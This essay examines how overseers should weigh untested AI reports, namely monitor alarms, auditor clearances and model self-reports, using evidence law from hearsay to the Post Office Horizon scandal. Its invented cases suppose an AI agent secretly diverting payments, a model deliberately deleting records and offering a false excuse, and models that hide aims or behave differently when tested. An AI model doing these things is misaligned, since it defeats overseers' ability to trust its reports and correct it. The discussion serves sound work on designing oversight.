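# How much weight oversight decisions should give to AI reports that nobody can cross-examine

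## The question and the kinds of AI report it concerns

Overseeing an AI system means deciding what it may do, whether it is working as it should, and what to do if it isn't. The people who make these decisions increasingly rely on AI reports. One model may review another's actions and flag misconduct, or a model under investigation may give its own account of what happened. Often nobody can question the source in a way that would expose a mistake or a lie. When may such a report settle a high-stakes decision, and what should make up for the lack of cross-examination?

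In an invented case, the *payments alarm*, a company lets an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) pay its suppliers. A second AI system reads everything the agent does. One afternoon, the second system reports that the agent is secretly diverting payments. The finance director can switch the agent off, which leaves suppliers unpaid, or let the evening's payments go out and perhaps lose the money. Tracing the accounts would take days. The director can ask the second system whether it is sure and get an answer in seconds, but that answer is only more text from the same system.

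From here on, a *report* is a statement that an AI system offers to an overseer as true. It can be a verdict, a bare score or the system's long account of itself. The *overseer* is whoever must decide what to do about an AI system or its work, here the finance director. The second system is a *monitor*, which reviews the actions, outputs or internal activity of another AI system and reports on them. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own states, aims, reasons or past conduct. An *alarm* is a report that something is wrong, and a *clearance* is a report that nothing is.

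Two more invented cases cover the clearance and the self-report. In the *release clearance*, an AI auditor examines a developer's finished new model and reports that it has no hidden aim, meaning a goal it pursues in secret. The developer's release board must decide whether to let the public use the model. In the *excuse*, a model has deleted records that its instructions told it to leave alone. When investigators ask why, it answers that it misread the instruction. The review panel will reword the instruction and put the model back to work if that is true, but will withdraw the model if it deleted the records on purpose.

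After an alarm, the finance director usually at least knows which accounts to look at. A clearance gives the release board no such starting point, so to check the auditor's work, the board would have to redo much of the audit.

### Checking a claim, or trusting its source

Some AI output needs almost no trust. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It ran to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. But Alpöge had released it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The next day, *Lean verification of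 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his own check of the proof. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and an independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. He did not need to judge whether Alpöge or Claude was honest. He posted his scripts so that anyone can repeat the run. Although he had accepted the proof, he was still drafting a readable account of the argument a day later, and the draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others that he had not yet proved.

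A proof checked in Lean still requires some trust, but in parts small enough to inspect. A person has to read the theorem's statement and confirm that it means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such announcements, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. This worry was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted its statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

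The kernel can also have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. People therefore use several checkers, hoping that they won't share a bug. Joachim Breitner also oversaw the making of a new checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, says that Claude wrote both the checker and that proof. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, and other people's checkers accepted the Riemann proof too, so Claude's work was not checked only by Claude's own checker. In the rest of this report, *corroboration* means this kind of support, from evidence that would not fail for the same reason.

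Michele Loi, in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), distinguishes verification from testimony. Anyone can verify a claim by inspecting it directly, so the identity of the source adds nothing. A hearer who has only testimony must ask what the source knows and what it might gain by misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) sets out an old dispute over whether someone's word alone can ever be enough reason to believe a claim. Reductionists deny that testimony has any authority of its own. Whichever side is right about testimony between people, an overseer has good reason to start from the reductionist position, because the AI system's competence and candour are in doubt.

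"This model has no hidden aim" is testimony. Nobody has defined a hidden aim in terms that a proof checker could process, so there is not yet a precise claim to prove. The payments alarm mixes two kinds of claim. A bank can confirm from its records whether money went to an account that isn't the supplier's, but not whether the agent did it secretly and on purpose. An overseer should separate the claims in such reports and check the ones that can be checked.

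Courts have faced the same problem with simpler machines. In 2003 officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the US-Mexico border, and prosecutors charged him with illegal re-entry. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had typed satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a tack on the map north of the border. He objected that the tack was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The appeals court agreed that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but allowed this one because a mechanical process had produced it. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argues that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, just as a witness's word does. She exempts machines that merely pass on what a person said or serve as tools. An AI monitor's verdict on an agent's intentions is clearly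 the kind of evidence that concerns her.

Testing how a source behaves is a middle course between checking its claim and taking its word for it. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) test models on choices between two options where no right answer is available. They put the same question to a model repeatedly, then reword it or reorder the options, then add detail to the situation, and finally move to related situations. The longer the recommendation survives, the more support they assign to it. Recommendations that scored higher also tended to win more agreement among independent human judges, and the relationship was significant for six of the seven models tested. The method is useful, but a consistent recommendation can still be wrong, since an auditor with a blind spot for one kind of concealment could give the same clearance every time.

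### Why nobody can cross-examine the source

*Cross-examination* is questioning by someone with a reason to find fault, meant to expose error, ambiguity or dishonesty. The *Al-Khawaja and Tahery* judgment of the European Court of Human Rights records what one defendant's lawyers would have asked a witness who was too frightened to testify about a stabbing: why he had not spoken to the police that night, what view he had of a very quick incident, and whether he had any reason to protect the other men there. His answer to any of these questions could have discredited his account.

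An *untested report* is one whose content the overseer cannot check directly and whose source nobody has been able to cross-examine effectively. Reports go untested in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The AI that made a report may be unavailable for questioning. Suppose the payments monitor belonged to an outside vendor that has since replaced it, and only one line in a log remains. That line is like a written statement left by a witness who has died.

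The overseer may also lack the skill or time to test a report, even when its claim can be verified. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The finance director with an evening deadline has a similar problem but nobody to supply what is missing. Spending money, delaying the decision or hiring an expert can often solve the problem, and an overseer who could have solved it but didn't has a poor excuse for acting on an untested report.

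A report is hard to assess when its source answers every question but the answers prove nothing. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with information from animals and statements by absent people, because cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in any of them. This is easy to miss with language models because they reply in good prose. A rough idea of how developers make a language model helps explain why its prose may carry so little information about the model.

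Kristina Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, describes how developers train an AI assistant in two stages. In *pretraining*, they show a neural network hundreds of billions to trillions of word-sized pieces of text, and the network learns to predict the next piece. The resulting model can continue any text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant, so it may follow a question with another question. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on a much smaller set of selected dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Then, commonly, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Nobody compares what the model says about itself with what is going on inside it at any point in this process.

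A sentence such as "I misread the instruction" could arise in at least two ways. The model may have misread the instruction and be reporting that. Or it may have learned from its training text that people expect an apology and a plausible excuse after a broken rule, in which case it would produce the same words after a deliberate deletion. Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence only if it is about the machine producing it and is connected to the state it describes. She found that the models she studied failed this condition. They were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and her subject was statements about consciousness. A claim about deleted records is easier to check, because logs may bear on it. Šekrst also holds that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. By the same reasoning, a confession from the model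 would have needed as much support as the excuse does.

### Considering a report, weighing it and letting it decide

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence from its weight, while discussions of AI oversight tend to conflate the two. *Admissibility* is whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. *Weight* is how much the evidence, once considered, should affect the decision. In an example from *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a jury may hear an eyewitness but give the testimony no weight because it thinks the witness is lying.

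Admissibility also depends on the use. Courts in the English tradition generally refuse hearsay as proof of what it asserts, but accept it as proof that someone said it, where that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* cites the nineteenth-century jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who defended the rule against hearsay but thought a policeman preparing a case would be negligent to ignore it. Similarly, the finance director would be foolish to ignore the monitor. An untested alarm is a good reason to pull the bank records, but treating it as proof that the agent is a thief is a further step.

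In law, "weight" can mean the force of a single item of evidence, whether the whole body of evidence is sufficient, or how complete that body is. Here it means the force of the single report, which depends partly on what else the overseer knows. The encyclopedia gives the example of a husband with a history of violence whose wife has died. His history has a good deal of weight if she died of injuries at home and the court must decide whether she fell or he attacked her, but almost none if she fell down an escalator while out shopping.

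A report is *decisive* if it is likely to determine the outcome. The term comes from European human rights law. *Absent witnesses and other restrictions on the right to examine witnesses*, the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its own case law, defines it narrowly, so evidence that could merely make some difference does not qualify. The stronger the other evidence, the less likely the untested item is to be decisive. A *counterbalancing check* is a safeguard that compensates for being unable to test a source. For instance, a rule might let the finance director pause the agent on the monitor's report alone but require the director to have the bank's records before scrapping it.

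On this definition, the same report can be decisive or not, depending on what other evidence is available. If the bank finds supplier money in a stranger's account, the monitor's report is not decisive, because the finance director would stop the agent whatever the monitor had said. The auditor's clearance is decisive if every other test of the new model was inconclusive and the release board would have held the model back without it. The review panel's choice depends entirely on whether the deletion was a mistake, so the model's account of its own action will be decisive unless the panel finds other evidence of what happened.

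## What cross-examination tests, and how much of it works on a machine

An overseer needs to know what cross-examination would have done before trying to replace it. Lawyers list four weaknesses that questioning can expose in a human witness. The witness may be lying (insincerity), may have seen or heard wrongly (faulty perception), may have forgotten or misremembered (faulty memory), or may have used words that listeners take in a different sense (ambiguity). Lawyers call these the hearsay dangers, though Roth points out that they are present in all human testimony, including testimony in court.

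Ambiguity is easy to overlook. In one of Roth's examples, a man tells a police officer that he is "damn sure" who robbed him. If the officer repeats this to a jury, the jurors may suppose that the man was 99 per cent certain. Under questioning, he would have explained that "damn sure" means about 80 per cent to him. In another example, someone overhears a person say "Brrr, it's cold", and a lawyer offers the remark as proof that the room was cold, but the speaker was standing in front of an air-conditioning duct. A thermometer placed there would be just as misleading, and questioning it could not reveal where it had been.

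### How machine sources go wrong

Roth sorts the faults of machine sources into three "black box dangers". The first is falsehood by design, the machine counterpart of insincerity. It doesn't require the machine to have intentions. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures in pollution tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone programming it to. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to the food.

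Roth's second danger is inarticulateness, where the output leads its reader to the wrong conclusion. If a diagnostic system reports that a patient "most likely" died of some condition, the reader can't tell how much doubt those words leave. A worn battery can also cause it by making an 8 on a display look like a 6.

The third is analytical error, which takes the place of faulty perception. In the late 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses. Systems that learn from examples can go wrong without any such bug. Roth imagines one that is trained on three hundred street encounters, as classified by police, and infers that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal.

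The payments monitor could suffer from all three. Its vendor may have tuned it to look vigilant, its term "diverting" may cover any payment to a new account, or the monitor may have learned from poor examples that late payments are suspicious. Roth gives memory no separate category because machines don't forget as people do, which is fair for a breathalyser but less so for a language model.

### Roth's safeguards

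Roth would rather give jurors what they need to judge risky machine evidence than impose a general ban on it. She would begin with rules for how people design and operate the machines. A software expert who reviewed the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol device used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors in its code and believed nine could affect a reading. A court declined to exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been false, but the state's supreme court ordered changes to the program. Roth also suggests involving people with opposing interests in a machine's design, so they can dispute its assumptions before anyone relies on it.

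Before a trial, the opposing party should be able to run the machine with their own assumptions and see its earlier outputs. Someone who photographs an accident from several angles and shows the court only the picture that best helps their case should have to hand over the others. Roth would apply the same rule when analysts have run a DNA program several times on one sample.

At trial, lawyers could attack the machine's credibility by pointing to inconsistent outputs or to programmers paid by one side. Sometimes a designer or operator would have to testify. Roth also considers requiring corroboration. In the New York case *People v. Hillary*, two DNA programs disagreed about whether the defendant had probably contributed to a sample, and the district attorney had shopped around for a program that would include him. A rule requiring a second program to agree would have ended the case before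 trial. Such a rule would help less if both programs shared a faulty assumption. Still, the case should worry anyone who lets a company choose its own AI auditor after seeing what each one reports.

### Why American courts refuse to let defendants confront machines

The Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court used the treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh to explain the clause's history. Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged accomplice, had accused him in a letter and under official examination, and the jury heard both accusations read aloud. Raleigh suspected that Cobham would take them back and demanded that he appear. The judges refused, the jury convicted Raleigh, and the court sentenced him to death.

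Until *Crawford*, American prosecutors could use an absent witness's statement if it bore enough signs of reliability. The Supreme Court replaced this test with a procedural one. If a statement is "testimonial", which later decisions tied to whether its primary purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution, the defendant must have a chance to question whoever made it. An earlier chance is enough only if the witness is now unavailable. A judge can no longer excuse the lack of questioning by finding the statement reliable. (European human rights law is more flexible and lets other safeguards compensate.)

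The Supreme Court has applied this rule to people who report machine results. In *Melendez-Diaz* (2009), it held that laboratory analysts who had certified a powder as cocaine must testify. In *Bullcoming* (2011), it refused to let one analyst testify in place of another who had signed a blood-alcohol report, but Justice Sotomayor noted that the prosecution in that case had not relied on a machine's printout alone. According to Coleman's *Human Confrontation* (2026), the Supreme Court has not yet settled the status of fully automated statements.

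Lower courts have almost always ruled against the defendant. Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, finds that they gave three reasons: a machine is not a "witness", authentication rules already deal with reliability, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. One appeals court asked in 2008, "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?", referring to a laboratory instrument that analyses chemicals.

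The appeal to authentication is weak because authenticating a printout shows that it is what its presenter claims, not that its contents are true. In a 2019 Pennsylvania trial, prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired twice at a particular place and time. An appeals court said that cross-examination was impossible because a computer had generated the report automatically. It also rejected Weeden's challenge to the report on the separate ground that the report's main purpose was not prosecution. Yet one Massachusetts police station had found that the system worked less than half the time, and the company's employees routinely changed results at the request of police. Welton observes that the court could have given Weeden the error rates or let him call the programmers.

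The claim that nobody can cross-examine a machine matters a great deal to an overseer. If it is true and nothing else does the same job, the overseer cannot get an AI report tested by putting in more effort. The overseer does not need to settle what counts as a "witness" under the Constitution, because oversight is not a criminal trial.

### Access to the machine, scrutiny of the process, or a human witness

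Welton argues that access to the machine can achieve much of what questioning does. The defence can obtain the machine's error rates, much as a lawyer would ask a human expert about past mistakes. It can also change an input and run the machine again, which Welton calls tinkering, instead of putting a hypothetical case to an expert.

The best kind of access depends on the technology. When programmers have written a machine's rules, reviewers can look for errors by reading its source code, as they have done successfully with DNA software. The code of a system that learned from examples mostly shows how it learned, and very little of what it learned. Welton prefers access to the error rates and training data of these systems, and a chance to tinker with them. He also wants defendants to see outputs that prosecutors would rather withhold. In one New York case, the prosecution disclosed the top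 13 candidates from a facial recognition search and withheld another 230.

Measuring an AI monitor's error rate requires somebody to know the right answers. Welton gives the example of a system that detects drowsy drivers. If the people who labelled its test pictures missed the less obvious cases, the system can miss them too and still get an excellent score. Similarly, an error rate for detecting theft by AI agents is only as reliable as the investigators' knowledge of which agents were stealing.

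Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, in *Beyond the Witness* (2019), would shift attention from witnesses to processes. Roth's reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), describes how they divide evidence into two kinds. They would keep cross-examination for "person-based" evidence. For "process-based" evidence, such as a standard laboratory test, they want opponents to scrutinise the procedure directly, using error rates and fuller disclosure. They therefore think the Supreme Court decided *Melendez-Diaz* wrongly, because a chemist who routinely certifies results will remember nothing about the test in question, and questioning her would achieve little.

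Roth welcomes their tools but rejects the division. The chemist's certificate combined a machine's result with her own assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated. Her lack of memory is a reason to demand maintenance logs rather than accept that assurance unexamined. Roth also thinks cross-examination is overrated for people. An eyewitness who sincerely picks out the wrong photograph will probably remain sincere under hostile questioning. The jury would learn more from a recording of how the police presented the photographs.

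Roth's argument is the stronger one, and it applies well to AI. A monitor's verdict depends on a trained model, but also on the instructions people wrote for it, the records they chose to give it and the level of suspicion they set for raising an alarm. The finance director can question those people in the ordinary way. Calling the result "the AI's verdict" hides their choices, which are the easiest part to examine.

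Coleman argues that an accuser must be a live human witness. This is partly for reliability, since a person can take an oath, the jury can watch how the person behaves, and a guilty conscience may lead a false accuser to recant. But Coleman would insist on a human even if machines became perfectly reliable, because the main concern is dignity. Someone whose freedom is at stake should be able to face an accuser who acknowledges them as a human being and to take part in their own defence, and giving them computer code does not meet that need.

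Coleman therefore proposes a "proximate witness", the closest suitable person, who would testify on the machine's behalf. Courts would consider how involved this person was in the case, how well they understood the technology, how much of the process they could speak for and how far they were responsible for it. If nobody was suitable, the court would exclude the machine's statement. Coleman imagines a laboratory where robots and drones collect DNA, an AI system declares a match and a language model writes the report. An analyst with the time and authority to reject the report would have to review it, adopt it as the laboratory's own work and answer for it in court.

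Questioning an engineer is a poor way to find errors in a trained model. The engineer may know exactly how the company trained the payments monitor but not why it flagged this agent. Coleman accepts that a proximate witness will not be able to answer some questions. Roth's earlier article warned that a human expert who merely repeats a machine's output can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while nobody examines the machine.

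The dignity argument also depends on who is accused. Coleman is concerned with human defendants, so the argument doesn't apply to the payments agent. If the monitor had accused an accounts clerk, the argument would apply fully, whatever the monitor's error rate. Even when no person is accused, there is good reason to make a named person with real authority adopt a report before anyone acts on it, because that person can at least be held to account for relying on it.

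### Questioning a language model

In 2017, with systems like IBM's Watson in mind, Roth suggested that courts might one day question machines that can answer. She thought this could help clear up ambiguities, explore hypothetical cases and press the machine on inconsistencies. She wrote that an oath would add nothing unless a robot were programmed to show physical signs such as sweating. Language models can now respond to any question a lawyer asks, so the four weaknesses are worth reviewing again.

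Questioning still helps resolve ambiguity. If the finance director asks the monitor what it means by "secretly diverting", the reply may narrow the alarm to three payments to one account, which the bank can check. The reply is much weaker evidence of what led to the alarm, because the model may be composing a plausible explanation afterwards.

Testing a vague expression of confidence is better than asking the monitor what it means. The director's staff can give the monitor old payment logs that investigators have already resolved and check how often the alarms it labels "highly confident" are right. If 160 of 200 such alarms are right, the phrase means about 80 per cent on logs of that kind. The "damn sure" witness could offer only his own estimate of his certainty, which might also have been wrong.

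A machine can be tested for errors of perception and analysis far more thoroughly than a person can. The staff can take the log that set off the alarm, replace the suspicious payments with ordinary ones and run the monitor again, whereas nobody can make an eyewitness see the same robbery with a different robber. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the staff should run each version many times. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm in 90 of 100 runs on the original log. If it also does so in 88 of 100 runs on the altered log, the alarm has almost nothing to do with the payments and the director can discount it. If it does so in only 3, the monitor is responding to the payments, though they may still have an honest explanation.

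The staff should also vary details that ought not to affect the answer, such as the order of the entries or the wording of the instructions, as Vardi and Sedoc did with recommendations. A human witness would soon notice and could stay consistent by remembering the previous answer, which a model that starts afresh each time cannot do. An opposing AI system could also ask the questions, as in AI debate.

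Reruns are good at exposing honest mistakes but less good at exposing a source that behaves well only when it is being examined. The software in Volkswagen's cars gave misleading figures precisely when someone was testing them. A language model may likewise behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Cross-examination is a poor test of a language model's memory. A model begins each new conversation with only its training and the text it is given, unless its operators have also provided a store of past events. If the review panel asks the model a week later why it deleted the records, it may have no information about the episode except what the panel shows it. Its answer is then one more interpretation of a log that the panel can read for itself. A complete log is a better account of what happened than any witness's memory, but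 it may not show why the model acted as it did.

Questioning loses most of its power to expose insincerity when the witness is a language model. Human liars have to remember their story, keep it consistent with the known facts and risk punishment for perjury, so a contradiction can ruin them. A model has little to lose by contradicting itself, and may do so just because someone rephrased the question. The contradiction is a reason to give its answers less weight, because it shows they are unstable, but it does not show that the model lied. Consistent answers are no more reassuring, since a model that has learned to offer a plausible excuse can offer the same one every time.

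Questions can sometimes catch a machine in a falsehood. Roth cites two *Time* journalists who questioned a telemarketer and worked out that "she" was a robot programmed to claim to be a real person. But the journalists knew how real people answer questions. The review panel has no comparable knowledge of how a model answers when it has honestly misread an instruction, so the panel cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

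The release board is somewhat better placed because its staff could train hidden aims into some test models, mix these with ordinary ones and count how many the AI auditor wrongly clears. This would measure how well the auditor detects the kinds of hidden aim that people had thought to plant, but not how well it detects kinds that nobody had imagined.

All these tests require the system that made the report. Welton notes that software updates and retraining can change a machine's outputs, so a rerun on this month's version may be little evidence about last month's alarm. The finance director should insist from the start on keeping the exact input, the instructions, the settings, access to the same version of the model, and every earlier verdict, including discarded ones. Without these, the director can still question the vendor's staff, but can no longer run the tests on the monitor that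 no lawyer could run on a human witness.

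## When a method is reliable enough to be considered at all

When a finance director tests a monitor, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. American judges make this kind of decision before a jury hears an expert, and they exclude the testimony if the method behind it is too unreliable.

### The Daubert factors and Rule 702

For much of the twentieth century, US courts usually considered scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method behind it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court refused evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure because scientists had not yet accepted it. The US Supreme Court dropped this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two boys with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer's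 expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. Lower courts had excluded the eight experts' evidence because scientists did not generally accept their methods.

The Supreme Court told judges to examine the soundness of the method instead, and suggested five things to consider:

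- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how to use it, and whether people keep to them
- how widely scientists in the field accept it.

A method does not have to satisfy all five. The families still lost, because an appeals court applied the new test and excluded their experts again. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned a tyre analyst, the Supreme Court extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on technical skill or experience.

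Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must now show that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods, and (d) the expert has applied them reliably to the case. For example, a chemist who runs a reliable blood test on a contaminated sample meets (c) but not (d).

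The words "more likely than not" date from 2023. Before then, many courts treated the requirements as questions of weight, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Judges admitted doubtful expert testimony and left jurors to decide how much to believe it. An overseer does much the same by putting a monitor's verdict in the file with a note that its accuracy is unknown.

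### A proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who runs one without knowing how it works. For example, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

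The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The court could then have admitted the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee's example of evidence the rule would cover was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a disease.

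The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that lawyers were sceptical at the first hearing, on January 15, 2026. The second hearing, two weeks later, brought the most extensive opposition yet, though Overley thought the criticism was constructive in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* (2026). Of the 59 written comments the committee counted by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

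Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, argued that the term could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. In response, the committee changed it to "artificial intelligence". It also replaced the exemption for simple instruments, which critics called vague, with one for facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

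Another objection was that the rule would create an official route for AI evidence with no expert behind it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicted that this would lead to more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, who had advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, since an extra requirement cannot by itself make evidence easier to admit, although some lawyers might take the new rule as an invitation. The revised draft partly meets the objection. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would let a court accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

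Some critics wanted standards written specially for machines. The committee refused, because the same AI output would then be subject to different tests depending on whether it came with an expert. Other critics worried that a party with little money may be unable to hire someone to analyse a complex system.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether courts need the rule yet. The Justice Department said the problem had not materialised, while federal public defenders said they were already seeing the kind of evidence the rule would cover. One defender accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but argued that this changes once someone feeds the copy to an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom.

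Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. In May 2026 the drafting committee kept the revised draft for further study, wanting AI specialists and practising lawyers to examine the wording and help it decide whether an amendment was necessary. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committee, took no action on the rule in June and left it with the drafters, who met again in Boston on October 15. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which the committee has a separate draft rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

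Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. Courts would then exclude them unless they qualified for admission under the hearsay framework, which he considers well suited to such statements. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal has the advantage of excluding AI statements by default. But several hearsay exceptions depend on human motives, such as a patient's reason to be honest with a doctor, and it is unclear what would replace those motives for a language model.

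Whatever happens to Rule 707, the committee's draft commentary addresses a problem every overseer has, which is that sometimes nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result. The committee would have courts reject such evidence in most cases, but would let an expert justify admitting it by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. This is a sensible compromise for AI monitors, which few people could explain in full, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on the quality of the studies.

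### Who has to prove that the machine works

Under Rule 702 and the proposed Rule 707, the party relying on the evidence must show that it is reliable. English criminal law once had a similar rule for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this burdensome and recommended repeal, which took effect in 2000. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so a defendant had to point to some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about the computer.

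At that time the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey where about £74,000 appeared to be missing. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its records. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant.

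Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Horizon's faults came to light largely because 555 claimants sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that its original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. A public inquiry concluded in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

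The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office failed to disclose problems it should have, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court examined the evidence against them. Section 69 might not have saved them, because a certificate signed out of habit gives little protection, and the High Court judge found that Fujitsu staff had used stock wording in witness statements about Horizon's records. But the presumption made things worse, because defendants had to find faults in a system whose records belonged to their accuser and its supplier.

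In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to reform the presumption, which was still law when the call closed that April. Reformers face the same difficulty as Rule 707's drafters, since nobody wants to call an expert to prove the time on a text message.

In AI oversight, whoever holds the records should have to prove that the method is reliable. The vendor of the payments monitor knows its test results and other customers' complaints, so it should have to produce both before the finance director relies on an alarm. The developer that wants its model released should have to show that its AI auditor can find hidden aims. It is reasonable to presume that a machine works when it produces simple records, such as the time of a payment, because a mistake will soon conflict with other evidence.

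Horizon's mistakes did conflict with the subpostmasters' insistence that they had taken nothing, but the Post Office treated those denials as lies. If a company likewise dismisses denials and counts every alarm from its payments monitor as a detected theft, the monitor will appear to have no false alarms.

### A drug dog's training record

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) shows a third possibility, in which a source that passes a test gets a presumption in its favour. In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris for an expired number plate. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the vehicle and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, and the search found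 nothing of interest.

Florida's supreme court required the drug-detection dog's field record, including false alerts, but Wheetley, the officer, had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement. Justice Kagan reasoned that field records can mislead because usually nobody finds out when a dog misses drugs, and a dog that alerts where no drugs are found may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A controlled test avoids these problems because the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. The defendant may also question the officer about the dog's training.

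An AI monitor raises the same difficulty. The finance director will rarely hear of a theft that the monitor missed, and an alarm that the bank cannot confirm may still be true. Testing the monitor on old payment logs with staged thefts added solves this, because the staff know which logs contain the staged thefts.

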